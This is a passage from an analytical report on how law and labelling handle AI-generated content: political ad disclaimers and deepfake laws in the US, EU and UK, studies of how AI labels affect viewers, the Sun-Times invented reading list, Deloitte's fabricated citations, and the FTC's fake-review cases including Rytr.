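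The real share of advertisements with a notice is probably even lower, because the project finds some advertisements by searching for AI notices and so is more likely to miss unlabelled ones. It finds others through news reports or its staff's observations. The project could sort the advertisements, including those that didn't mention AI, by the party their sponsors supported.

### Laws that name the sponsor

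US federal law requires political committees to identify themselves on their paid public advertising. If no candidate authorized the advertisement, the notice must say so and give the payer's full name with a street address, telephone number or web address. On television, a party committee or super PAC must also state aloud that it "is responsible for the content of this advertising". The misled donor would want very similar information from the flood charity. These requirements apply whether a camera or a generator made the pictures.

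The EU and the UK have similar laws with different gaps:

| | US federal disclaimers | EU Regulation 2024/900 | UK digital imprints |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whom the notice names | The payer | The sponsor and, where relevant, whoever ultimately controls it | The promoter, and anyone on whose behalf it publishes |
| Other information | Contact details; whether a candidate authorized it | The election or law concerned; use of targeting; a link to a fuller notice | Postal addresses |
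| Unpaid posts | Mostly exempt | Personal opinions exempt | Covered only for parties, candidates and certain other campaigners |

The EU regulation has applied in full since 10 October 2025. The fuller notice that accompanies each advertisement includes the amount spent and the origin of the money, such as whether it came from inside the EU. The regulation covers attempts to influence legislation as well as elections. If the flood charity ran paid advertisements for a bill on flood defences, it might have to identify itself under this regulation, although the deepfake label under the EU's AI Act would still not have to include its name.

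The UK rules come from the Elections Act 2022 and took effect in November 2023. They define the promoter as the person who causes the material to be published, which is nearly the definition of a publisher in the flood example. The imprint must be part of the material where this is reasonably practicable, so that it stays with a video when people share it.

Reposting weakens all of these notices. A supporter can crop a name out of a video as easily as an AI label. Under the UK rules, someone who shares unaltered material with its imprint doesn't need to add their own. Someone who alters the material may need a new imprint, but the rules don't cover an ordinary voter who posts without payment. The federal notice also depends on a paid placement, so the requirement doesn't cover a free copy, even one that spreads further than the original.

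Unpaid content may also matter more in the EU than lawmakers intended. Google and Meta stopped selling political advertising there in autumn 2025 rather than comply with the regulation. Campaigns can still post on their own accounts. Viewers of those posts can see the account's name but not the detailed notice that accompanies a paid advertisement.

A sponsor's name can also be accurate but unhelpful. *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs* (Koltai, 2026) analysed more than 300 online video campaigns that the AI industry's political committees had paid for, though the advertisements were not necessarily made with AI. A group called Think Big praised a Democrat in Utah for having "fought back against MAGA", while another advertisement from these committees promoted a Republican in Texas as a "MAGA warrior". Voters cannot tell from the name "Think Big" that the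 AI industry has an interest in the race.

The EU's rule on controlling entities might expose a group's funder, but only if the funder also controls the group. The UK's rule might do so if the group publishes on somebody else's behalf. US federal law does not require the notice on an advertisement to list donors. Super PACs report their donors to the FEC, so a determined voter can look them up, but some other groups avoid reporting them at all. NOTUS's *Michigan Democrats Allege ‘Dark Money’ Group Violated TV Ad Rules* explains that a group can praise a candidate without filing reports if it avoids "magic words" such as "elect" or "support". Broadcast advertisements that mention a candidate shortly before an election are an exception.

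### What the states require

The states have moved much faster than Congress. According to the R Street Institute, 20 states had laws on AI in election messages by November 2024, and 15 of those laws passed that year. Solender counts four states that prohibited some political deepfakes by October 2026 and 27 more that required disclosure. State and Federal Communications (2026) reports that legislatures in Tennessee, Vermont and other states acted in 2026.

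These laws differ a good deal in whom they bind and what they demand:

| Law | Whom it binds | What it requires | Position in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| California AB 2355 | Political committees | A notice that AI generated or substantially altered the advertisement | In force |
| California AB 2839 | Anyone who knowingly distributes certain deceptive content with malice | No distribution near an election, with exemptions | Judge struck it down in August 2025 |
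| California AB 2655 | Large online platforms | Removal of reported deepfakes near an election | Judge struck it down in August 2025; state appealed |
| Hawaii Act 191 | Anyone who recklessly distributes a deceptive advertisement | No distribution in election season without a detailed notice | Judge struck it down in January 2026 |
| Minnesota's 2023 law | Anyone who knowingly shares a deepfake to harm a candidate or influence an election | No distribution near an election, even with a label | Enforceable during litigation |
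| Montana SB 25 | Sponsors of negative advertisements with AI content | An AI notice | Judge blocked it for two plaintiffs in September 2026 |

WashU Law's *Political Media* gives the wording of California's surviving notice as "Ad generated or substantially altered using artificial intelligence". Hawaii's notice had to state that the media had been manipulated and that the speech or conduct shown had not occurred. If the sponsor had altered an existing video, the notice also had to cite the source of the original, which viewers could have used to find the unedited footage. Neither state's AI notice includes the sponsor's name.

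Colorado and Washington also require a tag in the file's metadata, according to *AI Restrictions in Political Ads* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley Rein. The alert says that in most states, a candidate shown in a deepfake can sue whoever paid for or sponsored it. To sue under the AI law, the candidate therefore needs the information in the sponsor notice.

Many advertisements fall outside the state laws. Texas's ban covers only state races and the last 30 days before a vote, according to Common Dreams, so it could not have applied to the NRSC's March video about a US Senate race. Maryland's ban applies all year, according to Axios' *Michigan confronts AI election deepfakes* (2026).

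It is unclear whether Michigan's law applies to advertisements about federal candidates. The law defines the advertisements it covers as paid ones relating to candidates for "federal, state, or local office". But it is part of the state's Campaign Finance Act, whose definition of "candidate" excludes people running for federal office. State officials told Bridge Michigan that federal candidates may not be subject to it. They had received only one complaint about an undisclosed use of AI since the law took effect in 2024.

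OPB (2026) reports that the Oregon Secretary of State's office is investigating Jonathan Lockwood under the state's disclosure law. Lockwood posted a series of AI videos on social media during an unsuccessful run for Congress. His identity was never in question, and the investigation concerns only whether he disclosed the use of AI.

### Why judges have rejected some of these laws

The Babylon Bee, a satirical website, challenged Hawaii's law requiring disclaimers on deceptive election-related deepfakes, and Judge Shanlyn Park struck down the requirement. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Hawaii Deceptive Election-Related Deepfake Disclaimer Requirement Struck Down* (2026) reproduces much of the judge's reasoning. The First Amendment has no general exception for false speech. Because the law restricted speech based on its content, the state had to show that the law was narrowly tailored to a compelling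 interest.

Park decided that it wasn't, because the state could instead answer false advertisements with accurate information, teach voters to recognize deepfakes, or use existing laws on defamation and election fraud. The state's expert argued that deepfakes spread too fast for a reply to catch up, and the other side's expert answered that the same is true of written misinformation. The law also punished a mere risk of harm to a candidate's prospects, which Park found too vague and too easy for officials to apply selectively.

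Complying would also have been hard for satirists, because the notice had to stay on screen throughout a video, in letters at least as large as any other text. Wiley's alert attributes the Hawaii and California rulings to the lack of an exemption for satire, but Park's objections went further.

California's ban on distributing deceptive content applied from 120 days before an election, according to Ballotpedia's *AI deepfake policy in California*. In *Kohls v. Bonta*, Judge Mendez ruled for plaintiffs who again included the Babylon Bee (Mendez, 2025). He accepted that deepfakes pose significant risks to elections but held that the state may not "preemptively sterilize political content", as quoted in The Washington Times (2025).

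Mendez rejected the platform law on different grounds, finding that it conflicted with Section 230, the federal law that protects platforms from liability for their users' posts. Bloomberg Government's *Musk-Challenged California Anti-Deepfake Law Struck by Judge* (2025) names Elon Musk's company X among the challengers. California appealed in September 2025. Both sides had filed their main arguments by March 2026, according to HLLI's *Kohls v. Bonta*, a page by lawyers for one of the plaintiffs.

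In Montana, a political committee called Accountability in State Government sent out flyers that altered photographs of candidates and added pride flags and preferred pronouns. Three of the candidates complained. Montana's deepfake law requires a notice only on negative advertisements, according to MediaPost's *Montana Deepfake Law Likely Unconstitutional, Judge Rules* (2026), which fits the court's finding that the law discriminated by viewpoint as well as content. *Federal court blocks Montana's AI campaign ad law* (Lutey, 2026) reports that the state can't stop the committee from using AI this election. According to AI Challenge Watch's *Accountability in State Government v. Knudsen*, the order protects only the committee and its treasurer, so the state can still enforce the law against others.

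Minnesota's stricter law has survived so far. Bloomberg Law's *Minnesota Political Deepfake Ban to Stay in Place During Lawsuit* (2026) reports that a federal appeals court refused to suspend it because the state legislator who asked had waited 16 months. X also lost its argument under Section 230, but MediaPost's *Judge Narrows Musk's Challenge To Minnesota Deep Fake Law* notes that the ruling did not decide the company's First Amendment claim.

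Sponsor notices are easier to defend in court. In *Citizens United v. FEC* (2010), the Supreme Court struck down limits on corporate political spending but voted eight to one to uphold the federal disclaimer rules. It reasoned that such notices inform voters without preventing anyone from speaking. A requirement for a short, neutral AI notice, like California's, might survive on the same reasoning. The laws that judges have rejected mostly banned speech or allowed it only with a notice that could ruin the message.

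### What AI labels do to viewers

An AI label can convince people that a machine wrote a message without making the message less persuasive. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025), about 1,600 Americans read AI-written arguments about public policies, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. The researchers chose at random whether to tell each participant that an AI model had written the message, that a human expert had, or nothing about the author. The messages moved people's views by almost 10 percentage points on average. Of those who saw a label, 94.6% believed it, but the AI label did not significantly change how persuasive the messages were.

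Older people may have reacted worse to an AI label than to a human one, but this result only just reached statistical significance, and age was one of five characteristics the researchers tested.

Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2025), in *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content*, used a larger and more representative sample of 3,861 people. Participants who saw an AI label on a news article about a proposed policy rated the article as less accurate. The label had little other effect, and making the use of AI more prominent reduced the label's effect on perceived accuracy.

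Even where labels lower belief, they lower it for accurate content too. In two experiments with 4,976 American and British participants, Altay and Gilardi found in 2024 that people trusted news headlines less when a label attributed them to AI, whether or not the headlines were true, apparently because they assumed that AI had written the whole article. Labelling a headline "false" lowered trust about three times as much.

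*That's another doom I haven't thought about* (2025) reviews this earlier work and extends it to images in a survey of more than 1,300 people in the US and the EU. Participants relied too much on the labels. They became less willing to believe true claims next to labelled AI images, and more willing to believe false claims next to unlabelled photographs. This is worrying for American elections, where most known AI-made advertisements have no label, because voters who get used to seeing labels on some of them may trust the unlabelled ones more.

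None of these studies tested a deepfake of a politician. The closest recent evidence is from Clark and Lewandowsky (2026), who showed people a deepfake of someone confessing to a crime or other wrongdoing. Some participants saw a warning beforehand that the video was fake, but many of them still relied on it when judging the person's guilt, including some who said they believed the warning. Voters who notice the corner label on a fake Talarico could well react the same way, though a video of an invented stranger confessing is not a very good substitute for one of a politician whom voters already like or dislike.

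### What viewers think of the sponsor

An AI label may hurt the campaign that uses it more than it hurts the message. In a presentation to Vermont legislators for the National Conference of State Legislatures, Kuckuk (2025) said research shows that labels have small effects, that their wording matters, and that they may hurt the campaign behind the advertisement. *In Disclaimers We Trust*, a 2024 New York University experiment that Kuckuk cites, showed people advertisements by fictional candidates with AI notices worded like those in state laws. The notices lowered viewers' opinion of the candidate who made the advertisement.

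If this holds for real campaigns, a sponsor has a reason to leave the label off wherever the law allows it, because disclosing the use of AI would slightly hurt the campaign's reputation, while concealing it would not hurt the campaign unless somebody noticed.

Experiments on sponsors' names are older and don't involve AI. Ridout, Franz and Fowler found in 2015 that attack advertisements worked better when they came from an unknown group than from a candidate. Viewers may punish a candidate for an attack, but they have no opinion of a group they have never heard of. When the researchers also disclosed the group's donors, its advantage largely disappeared. For a group like Think Big, the federal "paid for by" notice gives the group's unfamiliar name but not its donors.

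## The Chicago Sun-Times reading list

In May 2025 two American newspapers, the Chicago Sun-Times and the Philadelphia Inquirer, distributed a summer supplement that recommended ten books that don't exist. A freelance writer had got the titles from a chatbot. Readers knew the newspapers' names on the cover and had reason to trust them, but neither newsroom had checked the pages.

### Ten invented books

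The supplement, "Heat Index: Your Guide to the Best of Summer", mostly contained harmless advice about kites, lemonade stands and moonlit hikes. It came with the Inquirer on Thursday 15 May and the Sun-Times on Sunday 18 May. Ten of the 15 books on its reading list did not exist. The first real one was number 11, Françoise Sagan's *Bonjour Tristesse*, according to Axios' *Sun-Times fallout* (2025).

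The invented books were plausible because the list attributed them to real authors. It credited Andy Weir, who wrote *The Martian*, with *The Last Algorithm*, a thriller in which a programmer discovers that an AI has become conscious and is secretly influencing world events. It credited Min Jin Lee with *Nightshade Market*, a novel about Seoul's underground economy. Lee said on X that she had not written it and would not be writing it.

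Other articles in the supplement had similar problems. Beres and Warzel (2025), in *At Least Two Newspapers Syndicated AI Garbage*, checked two of the experts quoted there. Cornell University said that no food anthropologist called Catherine Furst worked there. Mark Ellison, supposedly a coordinator at Great Smoky Mountains National Park, exists, but he runs his own company, has never worked for the park service and had never spoken to the writer.

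### The writer, the syndicate and the newspapers

Marco Buscaglia, a Chicago freelancer with a day job at AT&T, put the supplement together in February 2025. He told Beres and Warzel that he had asked ChatGPT for book recommendations and hadn't checked the answers. He also said he had seen freelance rates as low as $15 for 500 words, which leaves little time for checking. His name was on other articles in the supplement but not on the reading list.

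Buscaglia sold his work to King Features, a unit of the publisher Hearst that supplies newspapers with comics, columns and ready-made supplements. He said he had submitted a first draft, which King Features apparently accepted without substantive changes. Bauder (2025), in *Newspaper fires writer who used AI to create a summer reading list*, points out that it isn't clear who at the company was supposed to edit it. King Features said it had a strict policy against using AI to create content and that Buscaglia had not disclosed his use of AI.

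A ban like this depends on freelancers knowing the rule and admitting when they break it. Press Gazette reports that Crikey, an Australian news site, took down a contributor's articles because she had used ChatGPT. She said she had used it for proofreading and alternative phrasings. Crikey's guidelines prohibited AI, but nobody had sent her a link to them.

The Sun-Times circulation department chose the supplement and inserted it in the paper. The paper's owner, the nonprofit Chicago Public Media, told 404 Media that it had not reviewed this supplement or earlier ones from King Features, and that it had assumed a newspaper publisher like Hearst would have an editorial process (*Viral AI-Generated Summer Guide Printed by Chicago Sun-Times*). The cover read "Chicago Sun-Times" above the title and didn't mention King Features.

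Money was part of the reason. Melissa Bell, Chicago Public Media's chief executive, had approved the supplements soon after she started in 2024. Telander quotes her reasoning in *What the Sun-Times’ AI blunder says about the future of journalism*: "Let’s not sacrifice any revenue." According to Zorn (2025) in *Artificial Ignorance*, the Sun-Times charged print subscribers at least $3 extra for each "premium edition" unless they had opted out. At that minimum price, a paid Sunday circulation of 51,000 could bring in up to about $150,000 an edition. The paper had also just cut its editorial staff by a fifth.

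The Philadelphia Inquirer's role was much the same. Its article *A syndicated supplement published in The Inquirer had AI-generated content* (2025) acknowledges that the paper's name was on the supplement's cover, although its news staff was not involved in editing or producing it.

The number of other papers that used the supplement is uncertain. The Inquirer reports that King Features spoke of a "handful", but Bauder reports that the company named only these two.

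### Who took the blame

The first public complaint came four days after the Inquirer published the list, on the evening of Monday 19 May, when a book blogger called Tina TBR posted a photograph of it on Instagram. One of her followers posted it on Bluesky early the next morning. Ragan's *Chicago Sun-Times learns artificial intelligence the hard way* gives the rest of the timeline. A colleague emailed Bell at 8:44, and she at first thought the picture of the list was an AI-generated joke. The Sun-Times posted a short statement at 9:19, and 404 Media published its story at 10:46.

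A Sun-Times spokesman first said that the newsroom had neither created nor approved the content, but that any inaccuracy was unacceptable. In a longer statement the same day, the paper acknowledged that it should have told readers the supplement came from outside, and that readers expect "content with our name on it to meet our editorial standards." Miller (2025) reproduces most of that statement in *Sun-Times in AI flap*.

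Buscaglia took all the blame. According to The Public's Radio's *How an AI-generated summer reading list got published in major newspapers*, he wrote that the mistake had "nothing to do with the Sun-Times", which had trusted what it bought. This was generous, but it can't be right. Readers had no dealings with Buscaglia and his name wasn't on the list, so they relied on the newspaper's reputation rather than his.

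The newspapers' trust in King Features is easier to defend. Ragan considers it reasonable, and Zorn thinks time-pressed editors have to trust freelancers at some point, although he says someone should have looked the supplement over. Editors don't need to check a syndicated crossword, but a reading list consists of factual claims. An editor could have looked up all 15 titles in a library catalogue in perhaps ten minutes.

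King Features ended its relationship with Buscaglia. The Inquirer removed the supplement from its digital edition and said it was looking at ways to improve how it vets such material. The Sun-Times removed it too and didn't charge subscribers for it. On 29 May Bell published a long apology that listed five human mistakes, including her own quick approval. Belshaw, in *It's so emblematic of the moment we're in*, quotes her argument that AI had played a part, but that people had submitted, distributed and printed the stories.

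Chicago Public Media then changed its policy on licensed content, as a spokesman told Ragan:

- The content must clearly state where it comes from.
- The paper must not present it as the work of its own newsrooms.
- A new standards team, with editors from the newsrooms, must review it.

The review requirement matters most. With only the other two changes, the supplement would have named King Features but still listed the same ten invented books. The company's general AI policy was still a draft, and it would not have covered an outside supplier anyway.

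### A record that names only the chatbot

A label under the list reading "Generated with ChatGPT" would have been useful. King Features said it didn't know AI had been used, and the newspapers had not checked, so a marking their software could detect might have stopped the list before publication. The label would also have given readers a reason to look up the titles before asking for them in a bookshop.

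However, the same line would also have been true of a list that an editor had checked book by book. It would have named OpenAI, which had no say in what either newspaper printed. Subscribers already knew to call the Sun-Times if they wanted their $3 back, but readers couldn't see that Buscaglia and King Features were involved, and the line would not have named either of them.

It would also have been hard to get the record to readers. Provenance metadata is attached to a file, and the list probably passed through several files before it was printed. Copying text from a chat window into a draft would leave any manifest behind, and printing removes whatever metadata is left. A text watermark, a statistical pattern in the choice of words, can survive copying and even printing, but it would be hard to detect in 15 short blurbs, especially after an edit. Tina TBR's photograph of the page might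 have carried metadata from her phone, but none from ChatGPT.

A printed page can still carry a notice that people can read without software. The cover could have said "Produced by King Features" at no extra cost.

### What signed endorsements would have added

The supplement also had a digital edition, which could in principle carry signatures. Suppose that everyone in the chain had signed it with an identity assertion:

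| Signer | Was the name already in the printed supplement? | What the signature could honestly have meant |
|---|---|---|
| Buscaglia | On other articles, but not on the list | He compiled the list |
| King Features | Not on the cover | It supplied the supplement |
| The Sun-Times or the Inquirer | On the cover | It authorized the supplement |

The signatures would have revealed the whole supply chain, which readers otherwise learned about only from the press. They would have added little to what readers knew about the newspapers, because there was no impostor. The names on the covers were genuine. (King Features could have issued an endorsement assertion too, but that only records permission to republish.)

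None of the signatures would have shown that the signer had read the list. The circulation department had authorized the supplement, which was reason enough to sign it. If the department had held the newspaper's key, it could have signed as easily as it put the paper's name on the cover. A reader's software would then have correctly shown the newspaper as verified next to *Nightshade Market*, a book that does not exist.

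A signature could have helped if only senior editors had been able to use the key, because the circulation department would have had to send the pages to the newsroom, where somebody might have read them. But a newspaper can get the same benefit without cryptography by telling its printer to accept only pages that an editor has approved.

### The EU's two conditions

The case is a good hypothetical test of the EU AI Act's exception for AI-generated text that a human has reviewed and for which someone holds editorial responsibility. It is hypothetical because EU law did not govern a supplement in Chicago, and the Act's labelling duties were still more than a year away. A list of holiday novels may well not be a matter of public interest, in which case it would need no label anyway, but we assume here that it is.

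The newspapers would probably meet the condition about editorial responsibility. They published the supplement under their own names, and the Sun-Times accepted that its standards should have applied. Its circulation department selected the supplement, so the paper arguably had the effective control that the European Media Freedom Act requires. The newsroom knew nothing about it, but that makes no difference because the company can be the responsible party.

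The list does not meet the review condition, because nobody seems to have done the fact-check that the European Commission expects. Neither Buscaglia nor the newspapers did one. If an editor at King Features read the draft, they probably didn't check the facts, since ten of the books were invented. The list would therefore have needed an AI label.

The duty to add that label would most likely have fallen on Buscaglia. He looks like the deployer because he decided to use ChatGPT, against his client's rules, while King Features and the newspapers made no decision about AI. The label would therefore have depended on him disclosing his use of AI, which he had already failed to do.

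Even if the newspapers had known about ChatGPT, they might have left the label off in good faith, believing that King Features had edited the supplement. The EU's voluntary Code would not have made them check whether it had, since the Code doesn't require a record of each text's review. Readers can't tell from an unlabelled article whether someone checked it or everyone assumed that someone else had.

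### Deloitte's report for the Australian government

The consulting firm Deloitte made a similar mistake soon afterwards in a report that Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations had commissioned for about A$440,000. The report, which the department published in July 2025, reviewed the system the government uses to penalize jobseekers who don't meet the conditions for their benefits. Christopher Rudge, an academic at the University of Sydney, noticed that it cited scholarly works that don't exist. It also contained an invented quotation from a Federal Court judgment. Deloitte had either not checked these passages or checked them very poorly.

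The department published a corrected version in October, with the quotation and the invented works removed. The new version included a disclosure that Deloitte had used a tool based on OpenAI's GPT-4o, but did not attribute the errors to the tool. Deloitte agreed to repay the final instalment of its fee. The department said that the report's substance and recommendations had not changed. Barbara Pocock, a Greens senator, thought Deloitte should return the whole fee.

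Deloitte's name was on the report from the start, so the department knew whom to ask for its money back, and it had a contract to rely on. The disclosure that GPT-4o was used gave readers a reason to distrust the other references, but it came only after Rudge had found the errors. A record from the tool might even have pointed to the wrong organization, because according to the corrected report, the department licensed the tool and hosted it in its own cloud account. An investigator who traced that account would have found the department rather than Deloitte.

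## The Rytr case and the liability of toolmakers

No regulator is publicly known to have penalized the voice-cloning company behind the New Hampshire robocall. But in September 2024 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer protection agency, accused another toolmaker, Rytr, whose AI writing tool could produce customer reviews, of giving its users the means to deceive the public. Fifteen months later the FTC set aside its own order against Rytr because it had decided that the company hadn't broken the law.

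### The review generator

Rytr sold subscriptions to 43 writing tools for emails, blogs, story plots and other uses. One tool was called "Testimonial & Review". The user entered a product name or keywords, chose a tone, a language and a level of "creativity", and got up to three drafts. For $29 a month, a user could generate an unlimited amount of text.

The FTC's main complaint was that the drafts contained details the user hadn't supplied. In its announcement of the final order, the FTC said these details were specific, often material and unrelated to the user's input, and that the review would almost certainly be false for anyone who copied and posted it.

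Two of the five commissioners opposed the case. *Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Melissa Holyoak* (Holyoak, 2024) gives the complaint's figures for heavy use. The complaint alleged that 24 subscribers had each generated more than 10,000 draft reviews, 114 had generated more than 1,000, and 630 had generated more than 100. Even if the larger groups include the smaller ones, that comes to at least 380,000 drafts, but the complaint didn't identify any that anyone had posted.

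The FTC charged that Rytr had supplied the "means and instrumentalities" of deception and that offering the tool was an unfair practice. Under US law, a practice is unfair if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that the benefits don't outweigh. Rytr settled, and Consumer Reports (2024) urged the FTC to approve the settlement, arguing that the service's likely use was to produce fraudulent reviews that would "poison the marketplace of information". The FTC approved it in December 2024 by three votes to two.

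The order banned Rytr from offering any service dedicated to or promoted as generating reviews. The ban had limited practical effect because Rytr had already withdrawn its review tool. A user who wanted a fake review could also ask a general-purpose chatbot for one, or presumably get something similar from Rytr's own blog tool.

### Means and instrumentalities

The other dissent, *Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson* (Ferguson, 2024), traces the theory behind the main charge to a 1922 Supreme Court case. The Winsted Hosiery Company had sold clothing with labels that falsely described it as wool. It argued that it hadn't deceived anyone, because the retailers knew the labels were false. The Court held the company responsible anyway, because it had given the retailers the means to defraud shoppers.

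The FTC's *Order Reopening and Setting Aside Order*, which ended the Rytr case, recognizes three situations in which the theory may apply:

| Situation | Older example | Why the FTC decided that Rytr didn't fit |
|---|---|---|
| A supplier gives sellers deceptive marketing material | Misleading list prices that shops repeated to customers | Rytr itself created no deceptive marketing |
| The product is inherently deceptive | Punch boards for illegal lotteries | The tool could also draft honest reviews |
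| The supplier knows, or has reason to know, that the customer will use the product to break the law | A clockmaker that kept licensing its trademark to a firm it knew was misleading buyers | The complaint didn't allege that Rytr knew of any deceptive use |

The law firm Kelley Drye's *Amidst AI Crackdown Hype, FTC Stakes Out Aggressive New Position on Unfairness* pointed out in 2024 that the charge was unusual. Rytr itself hadn't told shoppers anything. The FTC used the same theory against the review platform Sitejabber, but Sitejabber had allegedly misrepresented the ratings it published, according to Advertising Law Updates' *FTC Charges Consumer Review Platform With Misrepresenting Product Reviews*. The phone carrier Lingo had also made a false statement of its own when it gave the fake Biden call an A-level attestation.

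Ferguson thought that the argument against Rytr would apply equally to the makers of pencils, Microsoft Word and Photoshop, since people can use all of them to deceive. He compared the case with the Supreme Court's 1984 Betamax decision, which held that selling video recorders didn't infringe copyright merely because some owners copied programmes illegally. He also thought that punishing a company for a product that helps people write threatened free speech. But he accepted that a toolmaker could be liable if its product had no reasonable lawful use, or if it knew or had reason to know what a customer was doing.

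Holyoak stressed that users chose the tone and decided whether to edit or post a draft. She saw some value in the invented details. Someone reviewing a dog shampoo might read in the draft that the shampoo reduces shedding, remember that their dog has been shedding more, and correct the review.

This is a rather generous account of how people use such tools, and the comparison with a pencil isn't quite right. A pencil doesn't make up a fact about the dog, and its maker has no record showing that one customer has written 10,000 reviews. Holyoak herself concedes in a footnote that some of the heavy users' drafts, apparently including those of a business, "seem likely to have been fake if used".

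The dissenters had a much stronger argument about the missing evidence. The FTC knew what some of the drafts said, so it could have searched review sites for the same sentences. Users might have rewritten them, but there were hundreds of thousands of drafts, and the FTC needed to find at least one that a shopper could have read to support a case based on harm to shoppers.

### The FTC changes its mind

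By December 2025, Ferguson was chairman and Mark Meador was the only other commissioner. They set the order aside on grounds that closely follow the two dissents. They also cited the AI Action Plan of July 2025, in which the White House told the FTC to review its past orders and seek to change or cancel any that "unduly burden AI innovation". Rytr consented to the change but hadn't asked for it. Broadband Breakfast's *FTC Vacates Consent Order Against AI Company Rytr* quotes lawyers at Hogan Lovells, who say the FTC has reopened a decision on its own initiative only a handful of times in 25 years, and nearly always to modify it.

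The legal reasoning doesn't depend on the Action Plan, and most of it is persuasive. The FTC was less convincing about the tool's benefits. As evidence of a legitimate use, it cited the complaint's description of a tool that quickly generated "genuine-sounding, detailed reviews", which a fraudster would also want.

Ben Winters called the decision "a green light for scammers" in the Consumer Federation of America's *CFA Statement on the FTC’s Corporate Pardon of Rytr* (2025), but that goes too far, at least for the people who post the reviews. On 22 December, the day Bloomberg Law's *FTC Vacates Order Limiting AI Tool for Holding Back Innovation* (2025) reported the reversal, the FTC sent warning letters about possible fake reviews to ten companies, which it did not name, according to Inside Privacy's *FTC Issues Warning Letters for Violations of Consumer Reviews Rule*. The law firm Fox Rothschild's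 *FTC Dismissal of Settlement with AI Company Signals Shift in Enforcement Focus* (2026) interprets the reversal as a shift from policing the technology to policing those who publish.

### One fake review, or ten thousand

One can argue that the toolmaker should be held responsible because it profits from its users, can see patterns of misuse across accounts and is easy to find. But only the business that posts the review decides to deceive anyone, which is a reason to hold that business responsible instead. The strength of these arguments depends a lot on the user.

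Suppose a café owner generates a single five-star review from an invented customer and posts it. The toolmaker can't tell the owner's request from an honest customer's without knowing who has eaten there, and it earns a few dollars at most from the request. Being easy to find is hardly a reason to hold the toolmaker liable, because the review names the café. The toolmaker could be sure of preventing the review only if it stopped writing reviews for everybody. The owner alone should be responsible, although a federal agency is unlikely to pursue one café.

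Suppose a marketing firm generates 10,000 reviews in a month and sells them to businesses it has never visited. No ordinary customer writes that many reviews. A researcher training software to spot fake reviews would need thousands of examples, but the toolmaker could ask what the reviews are for. If the firm is abroad and posts under invented names, the toolmaker's payment records may also be the quickest way to identify it.

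The argument about profit is weaker than it looks here, because Rytr profited from the promise of unlimited use rather than from each review. On its flat $29 plan, a subscriber's ten-thousandth review brought in no more money than the first and added to Rytr's computing costs.

The marketing firm and its clients should still be held responsible first. But there seems little reason to excuse a toolmaker that knows what such a customer is doing and keeps supplying it, and Ferguson's test would hold it liable. A test of actual knowledge alone would reward toolmakers for never looking at their own records, much as the EU's rules reward a client for not asking how its agency makes pictures. A "reason to know" standard removes some of that incentive, but it is unclear how much, because the FTC decided that Rytr's figures for heavy use weren't enough without an allegation that Rytr had reason to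 know of the deception, or even that someone had published the reviews.

The FTC had considered a similar rule for impersonation. According to Ferguson, it first proposed penalizing anyone who supplied the means to impersonate a business or government body, but commenters warned that this would catch unwitting suppliers. In 2024 it proposed covering only suppliers who knew or had reason to know that their product would be used for impersonation. An AI company would then be liable for the fraudster who copied the flood charity's logo only if it had grounds to suspect him. California law also requires an AI company to act against licensees that break the state's marking rules only once it knows of the violation.

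### Rules for the business that publishes

The FTC's rule on fake reviews took effect on 21 October 2024, a few weeks after the complaint against Rytr. Everything-PR's *FTC Fake Review Rule* (2026) lists six banned practices:

- fake or false reviews and testimonials, including AI-generated ones
- payment for reviews on condition that they are positive or negative
- reviews by managers or employees who don't disclose the connection
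- company-controlled review sites that pose as independent
- suppression of bad reviews, for instance through groundless legal threats
- the sale or purchase of fake followers, views and similar signals

A business may not create or sell a review that misrepresents whether the reviewer exists, whether they used the product or what happened when they did. It also may not buy such reviews about itself if it knows or should know they are false. The maximum penalty is $53,088 per violation, so if each of the marketing firm's 10,000 reviews counted as a separate violation, the theoretical maximum would be over $530 million.

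The rule defines a consumer review as something published on a site or platform that displays such reviews, so a draft in a user's account doesn't seem to qualify. This weakens the argument that an AI company "creates" a review when its model writes one.

The EU's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive similarly bans traders from submitting false consumer reviews, commissioning others to submit them or posing as consumers. It also prohibits misleading advertising, with or without AI, and applies separately from the AI Act and its fines. A "trader" includes anyone who acts in a trader's name or on its behalf, so an agency can be liable as well as its client. If an advertisement gives consumers enough information to make a purchase, it must identify the trader and anyone the trader is acting for, unless this is clear from the context.

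Neither law helps the flood donor much. She didn't buy anything, so the directive may not cover the appeal, and the FTC Act generally doesn't apply to genuine nonprofits. She would probably have to rely on charity or fraud law.

### How investigators tied the reviews to a business

Many of the FTC's AI cases are about companies that exaggerate what their AI can do. DLA Piper (2026) counts three cases since April 2025 over deceptive AI-related marketing, including one against Growth Cave over its claims about its "AI software". A case from April 2026 is more relevant here because the company allegedly used software to write statements attributed to supposed fans.

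TruHeight sold supplements that were supposed to make children taller. The FTC alleged that it had no adequate evidence for this, that employees had written several thousand five-star customer reviews on its website, and that bots posing as real people had posted software-generated comments on its Facebook and Instagram pages. According to Truth in Advertising, a consumer group, the FTC says that TruHeight bought more than 150 fake profiles, which used chatbots such as ChatGPT. Ferguson voted for the complaint, which charged the company and its two founders but no chatbot maker. The company and founders settled, and the final order requires them to pay $750,000.

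The business was easy to identify because the fake praise was on TruHeight's own pages and promoted its products. The FTC still had to show that the company was behind the praise, and Truth in Advertising quotes a co-founder's email as part of the evidence. A watermark in the comments might have helped show that software wrote them, but not who was running the software. It would also have missed the thousands of reviews that employees wrote themselves.

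A second case shows what investigators do when a business hides its name. The FTC's *Complaint for Permanent Injunction, Monetary Judgment, Civil Penalty Judgments, and Other Relief* (2026), which the Justice Department and Illinois filed in May, accuses Premium Home Service, a company near Chicago, of posing as thousands of local repair firms. The factual allegations don't mention AI, though the reviews are as repetitive as a chatbot's. The evidence that they were fake and came from the company or people working for it includes the following:

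- A "Lance Smith" gave 29 of the invented firms five stars, but he wasn't in the company's customer database.
- A reply to one of his reviews thanked "James".
- Dozens of reviewers of American repair firms used email addresses from foreign educational institutions, including universities in Thailand and Kenya.
- Twelve five-star reviews of the company's app appeared to come from accounts created at the same internet address.
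- The company admitted using third parties to write or change reviews, and knowing that some reviews didn't come from customers.

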